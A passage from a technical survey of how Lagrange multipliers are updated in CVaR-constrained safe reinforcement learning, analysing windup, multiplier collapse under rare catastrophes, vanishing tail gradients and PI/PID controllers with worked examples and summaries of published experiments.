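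In the example with d = 15, this does not change the five-to-one ratio while λ is above 15ρ, because rises and falls in λ both scale with ρ. Below that level, λ can shrink by a fixed proportion each round. The policy also benefits sooner, because the target drops as soon as the signal turns negative. Liu and colleagues tested the method on optimisation, resource allocation and ranking problems, but not on reinforcement learning or CVaR.

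### Windup and the separated integral

Integrator windup is a related problem in control engineering. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) explains that when a controller's output reaches a physical limit, the process stops responding to feedback, but the integral keeps accumulating error that has to unwind later. A standard remedy corrects the controller's input by the difference between the output before and after the limit is applied. In Lagrangian training, the weight λ/(1 + λ) has a similar ceiling at 1. Near that ceiling, increases in λ barely change the weight but still have to be undone later.

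*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) requires the probability of staying safe over 40 steps to be at least 99.9 per cent. The signal is the required probability minus the estimated one, so it ranges from −0.001 to 0.999. If ten early rounds have signals of about 0.5, their sum is about 5, and a perfectly safe policy needs about 5,000 rounds to bring it back to zero.

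Their algorithm adds a proportional term, which responds to the current signal alone, and sets λ to K_P × signal + K_I × I, with a floor at zero. I is the running sum, also kept from going negative. Integral separation then limits what enters the sum:

- a signal above 0.2 adds nothing;
- a signal between 0.05 and 0.2 counts at 30 per cent;
- a signal below 0.05, including any negative one, counts in full.

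The sum can now grow by at most 0.06 per round, and undoing that growth takes 60 safe rounds instead of 999. During a severe violation, the proportional term supplies the penalty. With K_P = 15, a signal of 0.5 immediately gives λ = 7.5, and that penalty disappears as soon as the violation ends.

Peng and colleagues tested the separated method on a simulated car following another car closely, with five runs per method. At required probabilities of 90 and 99.9 per cent, it met the constraint and had the highest reward among the methods that did. An integral-only update with a gain of 18 roughly met the constraint but oscillated at the 90 per cent setting. Proportional-only updates missed the required probability with a gain of 12, and with a gain of 80 they also oscillated.

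For the ablation, Peng and colleagues picked five starting policies that were safe less than half the time. Without separation, the sum rose sharply, the policy became fully safe, and its reward stayed low while the sum slowly fell. With separation, the sum did not overshoot and the reward was higher. They show these results as learning curves, without final figures. The starting policies they picked were the ones most likely to cause overshoot.

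*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) varied K_P and K_I over a sixteenfold range each at the 90 per cent safety level, and the partial weight, normally 30 per cent, from 10 to 50 per cent. Average reward stayed between 21.3 and 23.0, and average safety between 88.2 and 91.6 per cent. At the largest K_P, though, safety varied by 6.6 percentage points between runs.

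These experiments used 4,096 simulated trajectories per round, so the signal was far less noisy than a CVaR estimate from 30 episodes. Separation discards the largest positive signals, so it also treats rises and falls unequally. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 33, costs are exponential and the integral ignores signals above 10. Some batches exceed that cutoff by chance even when the policy is at the limit. Leaving them out raises the average estimate to about 36.5 and the true CVaR to about 38. Scaling the cutoff to the noise would reduce this bias, but a higher cutoff also lets more of the early violation into the integral.

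Integral separation relies on the proportional term to bring the signal below the cutoff. If that term is too weak, the integral never switches on and the violation persists.

### Letting the integral forget

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the running sum with a weighted average of past signals:

I ← I + w × (signal − I), with w between 0 and 1.

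Each round multiplies the influence of earlier signals by 1 − w. With w = 0.1, ten rounds at a signal of 75 bring I to 48.8. If the signal then drops to −15, I reaches zero in 14 rounds, compared with 50 for an ordinary sum. The paper's algorithm listing mistakenly adds w × max(0, signal − I), so I could never fall. The equation in the main text does not include the max.

The drawback of forgetting is that the integral can no longer hold λ at the right value while the signal is zero. A weighted average settles at the current signal, so λ becomes (K_P + K_I) × signal. If the problem needs λ = 1 and the gains add up to 0.1, the cost must stay 10 above the limit permanently. Larger gains shrink this gap but amplify the noise in each estimate.

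Zhang and colleagues compared three updates on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, with an expected-cost limit of 25. In their plots, the version with an ordinary integral often exceeded the limit and had erratic returns, the proportional-only version had low returns, and the weighted average met the limit with good returns. They attribute the proportional-only result to a steady-state error, but the weighted average leaves the same kind of error, so its success may also depend on the choice of gains. They report no numbers for this comparison. Their published violation counts, such as 20 with a conservative cost critic and 60 without, come from tests of other parts of the algorithm. Like the other two methods, this one has no published test on CVaR.

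### Stopping the integral at a boundary

The PPO variant of Hou and colleagues freezes the integral when λ is at 0 or its cap of 50 and the signal would push λ past that limit. Integral windup matters more than usual here because each round adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous λ instead of computing λ afresh, so a leftover positive integral keeps raising λ after the violation has ended.

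In an ablation with five seeds and 500,000 steps, removing the freeze raised the CVaR of the cost per step at α = 0.05 from 0.414 to 0.668 on a button-pressing task, from 0.515 to 0.554 on a box-pushing task and from 0.007 to 0.008 on a hopping robot. The differences are smaller than or similar to the spread between seeds, which was 0.325 for the first figure, and Hou and colleagues do not claim that they are significant. The controller also received the mean cost, so the CVaR figures measure only a side effect.

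In the longer main runs, λ was above zero in only 14 per cent of policy updates. The freeze therefore probably acted mostly at the lower boundary, where it stops a negative integral from building up and delaying the response to the next violation.

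## Multiplier collapse

Multiplier collapse is the opposite failure from overshoot. λ falls to or near zero while the true CVaR is still above the limit, and the policy then trains almost entirely on reward.

### When zero is the right value

A zero multiplier is correct if the policy with the highest return already has a CVaR below d, because the limit then does not reduce the achievable return. This case looks the same as a collapse in the training log, with λ at zero and recent estimates mostly below the limit. A better check is to freeze the policy and run many fresh episodes. If 2 per cent of episodes are catastrophic, the chance that 300 episodes include none is about 1 in 430.

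A fall in λ counts as collapse only when λ is meant to control the tail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies for 100 episodes each and measured CVaR at α = 0.1. On a pushing task with a cost limit of 25, policies from a Lagrangian algorithm that constrains mean cost had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Subtracting the limit gives a mean signal of −17 and a tail signal of +51. A multiplier driven by the mean should fall in this case because the mean constraint has slack.

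### Batches without a catastrophe

If 2 per cent of episodes have a cost of 250 and the rest have zero cost, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 250 × 0.02/0.1 = 50, twice a limit of 25. A batch of 30 episodes contains no high-cost episode with probability 0.98^30, or 55 per cent, in which case the estimate is zero and the signal (the estimate minus the limit) is −25. A batch with one high-cost episode gives an estimate of 250/3 = 83.3 and a signal of 58.3.

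With K_I = 0.02, an empty batch lowers λ by 0.5 and a batch with one catastrophe raises it by 1.17. Starting from λ = 2, an unlucky run looks like this:

| Round | Catastrophes | CVaR estimate | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 83.3 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

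The true CVaR is 50 in every round. In general, λ reaches zero before the next catastrophe if the number of consecutive empty batches is at least λ/(K_I d). With a share p of catastrophic episodes, the probability of such a run is

(1 − p)^(N λ/(K_I d)).

From λ = 2 this takes four empty batches, which has a probability of 9 per cent at p = 0.02. A policy exactly at the limit has p = αd/L, where L is the cost of a catastrophe. That is 1 per cent here, and the probability rises to 30 per cent. Substituting p = αd/L gives approximately

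exp(−αNλ / (K_I L)).

The limit d cancels because a stricter limit makes λ fall more slowly but also makes catastrophes rarer. Collapse becomes more likely with a higher gain, a more severe catastrophe or a smaller batch. Increasing the batch from 30 to 120 episodes per round reduces the probability of collapse from 30 per cent to under 1 per cent.

On the same problem, the multiplier collapses much more slowly if the update uses the mean cost. Because only catastrophes have nonzero cost, the mean is a tenth of CVaR, so the equivalent limit is 2.5 and the equivalent multiplier is 20. An empty batch lowers that multiplier by 0.05, so it takes 400 empty batches to reach zero instead of four. The factor of 100 is the k² from the oscillation analysis, with k = 10 for costs that lie entirely in the tail.

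Collapse is less severe when costs are less extreme. If the worst three ordinary episodes average 20, an empty batch lowers λ by only K_I × (25 − 20) = 0.1. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger when episodes are either harmless or disastrous. Tangri and Calliess prove a related result, that the relative variance of the estimated probability of breaking the limit grows in proportion to 1/(pN), where pN is the average number of violating episodes in a batch. The share of empty batches also depends on pN and is about e^(−pN).

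### The floor at zero

Once λ reaches its floor of zero, its value no longer depends on earlier events. A run with ten past catastrophes and a run with none both continue from zero, and λ rises again only in response to new violations.

Meanwhile the policy becomes riskier. If the share of catastrophic episodes rises to 10 per cent before λ responds, the estimate averages 197 and one round adds about 3.4 to λ. A collapse can therefore make λ overshoot its old value of 2, and it then takes seven empty batches to come back down.

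The floor discards part of the downward signal, so λ is always at least its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all signals. If λ stays bounded, the long-run average of the estimate therefore cannot stay above d. This means the floor does not cause the loss, and collapse is temporary when the estimate is nearly unbiased, as it is here.

### Collapse that lasts

Collapse can last if the average signal is negative while the true CVaR is above the limit. Suppose the designer sets α = 0.02 to target the catastrophes directly, which makes the true CVaR 250. With 30 episodes per batch, the estimate is the highest cost in the batch, which is 250 in 45 per cent of batches and zero otherwise, an average of 114. With a limit of 150, the average signal is −36 and λ drifts down, although the true CVaR is 100 above the limit.

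If the policy does not change, λ is exactly zero after about 35 per cent of rounds and averages about 165 × K_I, which is 3.3 at K_I = 0.02 and 0.03 at K_I = 0.0002. A smaller gain makes temporary collapse less likely, but it keeps λ closer to zero when the collapse lasts.

Using different rates to raise and lower λ can also drive it to zero, even when the CVaR estimate is almost unbiased. In the first example, at α = 0.1, positive signals contribute an average of 38.4 per round and negative signals 13.6, so the plain update raises λ. Li and colleagues give about 0.1 for rises and 0.9 for falls as an example of their adaptive rates early in training. If the rates stayed at those values, the contributions would be 3.8 and 12.2, and λ would drift to zero even though the true CVaR is twice the limit.

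A poorly fitting distributional formula may also cause a low estimate. In an appendix, Jung and colleagues replaced the Gaussian tail in WCSAC with a Weibull tail on one of the navigation tasks where WCSAC had exceeded its target violation rate. The modified version met the target at α = 0.1 and 0.2. This suggests that the Gaussian formula was the main reason for the excess violations on that task. The plots show return and violation rate, but not how λ changed.

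### A penalty without a gradient

In CVaR-PPO, only episodes that cost more than ν have nonzero weight in the tail penalty. If a batch contains no such episodes, the policy takes a step on reward alone, however large λ is.

The weights can also vanish when catastrophes are common. If the algorithm sorts the batch and four or more of 30 episodes cost 250, the sampled threshold is itself 250 and no episode exceeds it. The penalty then has a gradient only when the batch contains one, two or three catastrophes:

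| Share of catastrophic episodes | None in the batch | One to three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 26% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 55% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4% | 61% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 12% | 88% |
| 30% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

If a collapse lets the share of catastrophes reach 30 per cent, almost no batches can push it back down. This is the sampled version of the zero-gradient region in the two-mode example. If catastrophes differ in cost, the gradient in the last column remains nonzero, but it mostly reduces their severity rather than their number.

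With small, unrestricted policy steps, rare large penalties make up for the empty batches on average, but not when the algorithm limits the size of each step. In the extreme case, every round moves the policy the same distance, towards risk after an empty batch and away from it otherwise. Whatever the value of λ, the policy then settles where half the batches are empty, at a share of 2.3 per cent and a true CVaR of 57, more than twice the limit of 25. A learned cost critic weakens the effect, because it can still predict cost for the actions in an empty batch.

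*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) studies the same gradient for maximising the CVaR of the return. It calls a policy's returns a tail barrier when the worst fraction β of them are all equal. If β is larger than α, the gradient is zero unless sampling error moves the estimated threshold above the barrier. The paper proves that the probability of escaping the barrier within n training steps is at most n × e^(−2N(β − α)²). For N = 400, α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and a million steps, this bound is below one in ten million.

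Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the short route passes through a zone that is guarded in 20 per cent of episodes. When the zone is guarded, the agent pays a random fee averaging 32, so the long route has the better CVaR. Early in training, 90 per cent of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and had the same low return. Standard CVaR training never learned the long route, because episodes that took it were not among the worst. They call this blindness to success.

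Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that the standard method also discards 95 per cent of its episodes at α = 0.05. Two other papers, *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), report both the discarded episodes and the vanishing gradient.

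These results apply only partly when CVaR is a constraint. The reward term in a Lagrangian uses every episode, so the policy can still learn from its successes, but the penalty term uses the same tail gradient. If that gradient vanishes, training continues on reward alone and the policy may become more dangerous, whereas training would stop if CVaR were the whole objective.

The proposed remedies address different columns of the table. Mead and colleagues keep all episodes but cut off returns above a cap. The cap follows a smoothed value-at-risk and has a minimum. In terms of cost, this keeps ν from rising above a level that a cautious policy can reach. Batches with four or more catastrophes would then have a gradient, but batches with none would not. Greenberg and colleagues instead sample dangerous conditions more often and reweight the results. If this raised the share of catastrophic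 episodes in training from 2 to 20 per cent, only 0.1 per cent of batches would contain no catastrophes. This method requires control over the training conditions, such as where a simulator places a guard.

### Softplus and exponential multipliers

Some optimisers need a parameter that can take any value, so an implementation can store an unbounded number z and set λ = ln(1 + e^z), the softplus function, or λ = e^z. Both keep λ positive without a floor, but z can drift far below zero.

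Suppose z starts at 2, and for 200 rounds the policy is so cautious that its tail cost is zero. If z moves by K_I times the signal, it drops by 0.5 per round and reaches −98. When the policy later returns to 2 per cent catastrophes, the average signal raises z by about 0.49 per round. Because of this windup at the lower end, z takes about 200 rounds to return to zero, where λ is 0.69. A multiplier with a floor reaches 0.69 in one or two average rounds.

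Differentiating through the softplus does not help much. Each step is then multiplied by e^z/(1 + e^z), which shrinks as z falls. After the same 200 cautious rounds, z has fallen only to about −4.5 and λ is about 0.01, but the upward steps are as small as the downward ones, so z again takes about 200 rounds to climb back.

The published tail-constrained updates mostly avoid the softplus problem. Jung and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* all apply max(0, ·) to λ itself. The PPO-Lagrangian code in FSRL configures its multiplier with three PID gains, which default to 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1, rather than a learning rate for z. The problem is therefore a prediction from the arithmetic, and it is relevant to anyone who replaces the floor with a smooth function.

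### Evidence from training runs

Tangri and Calliess report the result that looks most like a collapse. They trained CVaR-PPO with 30 seeds on IcyLake, a small grid where each visit to an icy tile adds a cost of 1, and allowed 2 per cent of episodes to exceed a cost of 5.5. Over the second half of training, 35 per cent of episodes exceeded it, compared with 31 per cent for unconstrained PPO. Both algorithms had an average reward of 1.0, so the penalty apparently had no effect.

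Empty batches cannot explain this, because with a third of episodes above the limit, almost every batch contains a violation and a plain update would keep raising λ. A penalty with no useful gradient or a gain that is too small fits the numbers better. The main text does not plot λ, so the cause is still unknown. On the two other tasks, CVaR-PPO broke the limit in 4.8 and 4.5 per cent of episodes and earned far less reward than PPO, which suggests that λ was active there.

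Tetteh and Fleming updated λ from the CVaR of the ten most recent episodes, which at α = 0.1 is the highest of the ten costs. On a navigation task with dense hazards, the only multiplier-based settings that kept a high return had λ close to zero and a mean cost far above the limit. This, too, is probably not collapse from empty batches, because the highest of ten costs is never below their average, so the signal would have been positive most of the time. Stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero but left CVaR above about 130, against a limit of 25. One variant drew about a quarter of each training batch from the costliest tenth of stored steps, which guards against batches without any cost, but its CVaR also stayed above the limit.

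Jung and colleagues provide contrary evidence. Their multiplier uses a quantile of the costs of 100 episodes and has a floor at zero. It met permitted violation rates of 5 and 2 per cent on two tasks, although it took longer than at looser settings. When the violation rate is 2 per cent, a batch of 100 episodes has no violations 13 per cent of the time. But costs in these tasks build up one contact at a time, so the quantile of such a batch can be only slightly below the limit, and λ then falls only slightly. This agrees with the calculation for graded costs, but it concerns a quantile, not CVaR.

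None of these experiments shows λ itself reaching zero while a CVaR constraint is violated. The vanishing tail gradient is documented both in theory and in training, but the empty-batch collapse has so far only been derived.

### Are short lapses harmless?

A few rounds at λ = 0 may do little damage if the policy changes slowly. For a policy at the limit in the first example, the next catastrophe arrives after about four rounds on average. In the linear model, a policy without a penalty moves a fraction 1 − e^(−4a) of the way to its unconstrained behaviour in those four rounds, which is 70 per cent at a = 0.3 but only 11 per cent at a = 0.03. A slow policy effectively responds to the average of λ over many rounds, and that average can be right even if λ often touches zero.

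The objection is weak for two reasons. First, when cost is weighted by λ/(1 + λ), fluctuations in λ lower the average weight. A constant λ of 2 gives a weight of 0.67, but a λ that alternates between 0 and 4 also averages 2 and gives an average weight of only 0.4. Second, a slow policy is more prone to cycles, since the largest gain that avoids them is a²/(4k²). Reducing a from 0.3 to 0.03 lowers that gain a hundredfold.

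A gain low enough to prevent cycles would also prevent temporary collapse. At a = 0.3 and k = 10, this gain is 0.000225, and the probability that λ falls from 2 to zero between catastrophes is negligible. However, λ also rises slowly, needing about 360 rounds to climb from zero to 2 with 2 per cent catastrophes. A low gain does not prevent lasting collapse. Preventing that requires a less biased estimate.

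## PI and PID updates with a tail signal

The plain update sums past signals, so the penalty peaks only when the violation is ending. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms that react faster, one to the size of the current violation and one to its change since the last round. Stooke and colleagues applied PID control to the multiplier in 2020, using mean cost as the signal. Both added terms respond to individual estimates, which makes the multiplier more sensitive to noise in those estimates.

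### One round of the PID update

1. The algorithm averages the cost of the episodes that finished in the round and subtracts d to get the signal.
2. It adds the signal to a running sum I and resets I to zero if the result is negative.
3. It computes the change in cost since the previous round and sets it to zero if the cost fell.
4. It sets λ = max(0, K_P × signal + K_I × I + K_D × change).

Suppose d = 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. If the cost rises from 34 to 40 and the integral I reaches 100, the signal is 40 − 25 = 15 and the change is 6, so λ = 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.06 = 2.56. If the cost then drops to 20, the signal is −5, I falls to 95 and the change counts as zero, so λ = −0.5 + 0.95 = 0.45. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.0 to 0.95.

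Stooke and colleagues count only increases in cost in the derivative term, so that it resists a rise without slowing a fall. They also smooth the inputs to the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages that keep 95 and 90 per cent of their old values each round, respectively. The derivative term measures the change over 15 rounds instead of one. The integral term uses the raw signal.

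The batches were small for estimating a tail. Each round ran 104 copies of the task for 128 steps. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so about 13 finished per round, and at α = 0.1 the tail contained about 1.3 episodes. Each episode also spanned about eight rounds, so its cost partly reflected older policies.

### Safety Gym results from 2020

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and averaged four runs per setting. When the four-legged robot had to press buttons, the plain update made costs oscillate, and a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200.

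On a second task for the same robot, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. With the plain update, raising K_I made the cycles shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation fell to the noise level once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for K_I below 0.1. These results were the best on Safety Gym at the time.

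A further comparison on the button task shows why a large K_I reduces return. With K_I = 0.1, the plain update removed the cost oscillations, but the weight λ/(1 + λ) jumped between its extremes during the first 500 rounds, so the policy updates alternately ignored cost and reward. A PI controller with K_I = 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady and achieved a higher return in the long run.

Noise in the CVaR estimate can cause the same jumps as in that run, through the proportional term. Without smoothing, noise of standard deviation σ moves λ by about K_P σ each round. In the exponential example with 30 episodes, K_P = 1 would make λ swing by about 1.8 with a mean-cost signal and 7.6 with a CVaR signal.

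### Later comparisons with the plain update

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the plain update with a PI controller on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with six seeds each and a mean-cost limit of 25. The table shows the share of training steps that broke the limit after a run first met it, and the best return after that point.

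| Task | Violations, plain | Violations, PI | Best return, plain | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| Goal | 47.3% | never met the limit | 18.8 | none |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The PI controller gave a smoother λ, but Spoor and colleagues conclude that it moves the stability problem into the choice of gains. They tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the plain update. For a signal of 25, the controller adds 0.0025 to the integral part of λ per round, while the plain update adds 0.875, or about 0.035 if the optimiser Adam rescales the step. In the linear model, a K_P of 0.0001 adds almost no damping, so the slow integral probably caused both the smoother λ and the failure on the goal task.

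Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, used a faster PID controller as a baseline, with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. With PPO and five seeds, it did better than the plain update on some tasks and worse on others. When a simulated racing car had to reach goals, the controller reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 81 to 72 per cent. When the car had to push a box, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent, and the average excess over the limit rose from 15 to 28. The shares varied by around 20 percentage points between seeds, so neither change in the share is reliable.

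Their results for two off-policy algorithms, DDPG and TD3, are harder to use because the main text reports figures for a box-pushing task and an appendix reports the same figures for a goal task, with the plain and PID labels exchanged.

All of these experiments updated the multiplier using an average cost, as did the tail-weighted PPO of Hou and colleagues. The claims below about CVaR noise therefore rest on the linear model, not on training runs.

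### The proportional term adds friction and noise

The linear model of the plain update, with policy deviation x, friction a and slope k, extends to PI control. Let S be the integral's contribution to λ. With a proportional term,

λ = K_P (k x + noise) + S, where dS/dt = K_I (k x + noise).

Substituting this into dx/dt = −a x − k λ gives

dx/dt = −(a + k²K_P) x − k S − k K_P × noise.

The proportional term raises the friction from a to a + k²K_P, which matches the general result of Stooke and colleagues for many parameters. It also lets noise affect the policy without first passing through the integral.

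Once training settles into a steady fluctuation, the averages of S² and x² stop changing:

2K_I k E[xS] + K_I²σ² = 0, so E[xS] = −K_I σ²/(2k),
−2(a + k²K_P) E[x²] − 2k E[xS] + k²K_P²σ² = 0.

Combining them,

Var[x] = σ²(K_I + k²K_P²) / (2(a + k²K_P)).

At K_P = 0 this is the plain update's K_I σ²/(2a). The PI version is larger when a(K_I + k²K_P²) exceeds K_I(a + k²K_P), which simplifies to

K_P > K_I/a.

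Neither k nor σ appears in this condition. The table uses a = 0.1, k = 1 and K_I = 0.01, so K_I/a is 0.1. The damping ratio is the friction divided by the least friction that prevents cycles, which is 0.2 in this case. The last column is the number of rounds a disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size.

| K_P | Friction | Damping ratio | Standard deviation of x | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
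| 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.22σ | 20 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.20σ | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.22σ | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.32σ | 32 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 5.5 | 0.68σ | 109 |

Damping improves with each row of the table, but the fluctuation is smallest near K_P = 0.04 and returns to the plain update's level at 0.1. Above that gain the cycles are already gone, and a larger K_P makes training noisier and slower to recover. Calculating round by round instead of in continuous time changes the first three rows by at most 6 per cent but raises the last to 1.02σ.

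The variance of x is smallest when K_P = (√(a² + k²K_I) − a)/k², where it equals σ² × K_P. This gain lowers the standard deviation by only 9 per cent at the value of a in the table, but if a were 0.01, it would lower the standard deviation from 0.71σ to 0.30σ. The proportional term therefore helps most when a is small and the plain update oscillates for many cycles, which may be why it did so well on the four-legged robot.

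### The same gains on mean cost and CVaR

This example uses exponential costs with 30 episodes per round, a = 0.3, and the gains K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 from the baseline of Zhang and colleagues. K_P is three times K_I/a (0.033), which is too high to reduce fluctuations. The table gives the long-run standard deviation of the constrained quantity, calculated round by round, and its size relative to the true value. The last column shows the results when the proportional term is smoothed with a moving average that keeps 95 per cent of its old value.

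| Signal | Plain update | PI, no smoothing | PI, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, true value 10 | 0.24 (2.4%) | 0.32 (3.2%) | 0.26 (2.6%) |
| CVaR, true value 33 | 3.3 (10%) | 10.1 (31%) | 4.0 (12%) |
| CVaR, gains divided by k² | 1.0 (3.0%) | 1.3 (4.0%) | 1.1 (3.3%) |

The unsmoothed proportional term does little harm with mean cost but triples the fluctuation of the true CVaR. Because k is 3.3 for the CVaR signal, the added friction k²K_P is 1.09 per round, and the policy overcorrects in every round. If we ignore the integral term, each round multiplies x by (1 − a − k²K_P), so the swings grow when a + k²K_P exceeds 2. At a = 0.3, K_P has to stay below 1.7 for k = 1, 0.16 for k = 3.3 and 0.017 for k = 10. A gain of 0.1, which is safe for mean cost, would therefore make training unstable if the policy changes affect only the worst tenth of episodes. PPO's limit on policy steps would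 stop the swings from growing indefinitely but would not remove them.

When catastrophes are rare, the proportional term can switch the multiplier on and off from round to round. Suppose again that 2 per cent of episodes cost 250 and the rest nothing, with 30 episodes per round, α = 0.1 and d = 25. If the integral term contributes 2 and K_P is 0.1, a batch without a catastrophe gives λ = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which the floor raises to zero. A batch with one catastrophe gives λ = 2 + 5.8 = 7.8. The multiplier is therefore zero in the 55 per cent of rounds without a catastrophe, even though the integral term still contributes 2.

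Whether this does harm depends on how the algorithm computes the penalty's gradient. If only sampled tail episodes contribute, batches without a catastrophe have no penalty gradient anyway, and λ is high in the rounds that have one. The penalty then reduces cost more strongly on average than the average λ suggests. A learned cost critic can supply a gradient in every round, and setting λ to zero in more than half of the rounds discards that information.

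### Smoothing and its delay

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, built smoothing into the controller itself. Their algorithm, νPI, keeps a moving average of the signal, ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν) × signal, where ν is between 0 and 1, and changes λ by

K_I × signal + K_P × (new ξ − old ξ).

At ν = 0 this is an ordinary PI controller. If the violation is worse than its recent average, λ rises faster than under the plain update. If the violation has eased, λ rises more slowly, and if it has eased enough, λ falls even though the constraint is still violated. With exact measurements, this prevents overshoot. With a CVaR estimate, a lucky batch has the same effect on λ as a real improvement.

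Sohrabi and colleagues also prove that common momentum methods are special cases of νPI. Ordinary positive momentum corresponds to a negative K_P, which removes damping, so momentum on λ tends to strengthen oscillations even though it smooths individual steps.

The νPI experiments used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. In one, a classifier was trained on census data under the constraint that ten groups receive positive predictions at equal rates. The multipliers were updated once per pass through the data, using exact constraint values from the full training set. With ν = 0, the controller amplified fluctuations in the constraints and became unstable, more so at larger K_P. With ν = 0.99, it reduced the largest violation faster than the plain update and reached a higher training accuracy (92.4 against 89 per cent). Because the constraint values had no sampling error,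 the instability probably came from noisy updates to the classifier's weights. Training a tail-constrained policy would add sampling error in the constraint.

In another test, an image classifier had to use at most 30 per cent of its weights in each of several layers. This constraint has no sampling noise, so the controller needed no smoothing. The gap between the most and least restricted layers was 1.8 percentage points, against 22 for the plain update. Raising K_P kept reducing the overshoot until the model began to break the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a large K_P and then searching over K_I. That advice suits exact constraints better than sampled tails, for which K_I/a is the more relevant ceiling.

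They also discuss dual restarts, an earlier method that resets λ to zero as soon as a constraint is strictly satisfied, and warn that a noisy estimate can wrongly trigger a restart. In the example with 2 per cent catastrophes, the method would reset λ in 55 per cent of rounds even though the true CVaR was twice the limit.

Smoothing reduces independent noise by a factor of √((1 − ν)/(1 + ν)), but it makes the average information older by ν/(1 − ν) rounds:

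| Share of old value kept, ν | Noise that remains | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 99 |

The delay weakens the damping, because only the part of the smoothed signal that moves in step with the cost contributes to it. With ν = 0.95, this part is about 28 per cent for a cycle of 73 rounds, the period of the plain update at a = 0.1, k = 1 and K_I = 0.01. It is about 4 per cent for the 14-round cycle that the unscaled CVaR signal produced in the earlier oscillation example.

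When cycles are much shorter than the memory of the average, the proportional term acts as a second integral term with gain (1 − ν)K_P. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and ν = 0.95, the extra gain is 0.005, so the controller behaves like a plain update with K_I = 0.015. For the CVaR signal, the proportional term lowers the damping ratio from 0.45 to about 0.39, which is why the smoothed controller fluctuates more than the plain update in the comparison above (4.0 against 3.3). Smoothing avoids the worst effects of noise, but at this setting it removes the damping that the proportional term was meant to add.

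### The derivative term

A derivative term makes the policy heavier rather than adding friction. If the term counted both rises and falls, the linear model would become

(1 + k²K_D) dx/dt = −(a + k²K_P) x − k S.

The derivative term slows all movement, including the approach to the limit. When friction is weak and λ starts one unit too low, it reduces the peak of x from 1/√K_I to 1/√(K_I(1 + k²K_D)). At K_D = 0.1, the peak is 5 per cent lower for k = 1 and 31 per cent lower for k = 3.3. The version that responds only to cost increases has the same effect until the peak, because cost is rising until then. The derivative term also lowers the damping ratio, so the version that responds to decreases as well would take longer to settle.

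This fits the results of Stooke and colleagues, who found that adding the derivative term removed the overshoot on the button task, with or without a proportional term, and slowed the cost's climb towards the limit. In two further runs they raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other, and the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually to the new limit. They caution that another term in their theory, which depends on the constraint's curvature, may cause instability.

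Noise creates a different problem for the increases-only version. Suppose the policy is not changing and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two estimates has standard deviation √2 σ, and the average of its positive part is

√2 σ × 0.399 = 0.56σ.

The derivative term keeps only increases in the estimate, so noise adds 0.56 K_D σ to λ on average even when nothing has changed, where σ is the standard deviation of each estimate. If the term also counted decreases, it would average zero, because each round's error would enter once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With 30 exponential episodes, 0.56σ is about 1.0 for the mean and 4.3 for CVaR. At K_D = 0.1, the default in the FSRL library, the unsmoothed CVaR version would therefore add 0.43 to λ on average.

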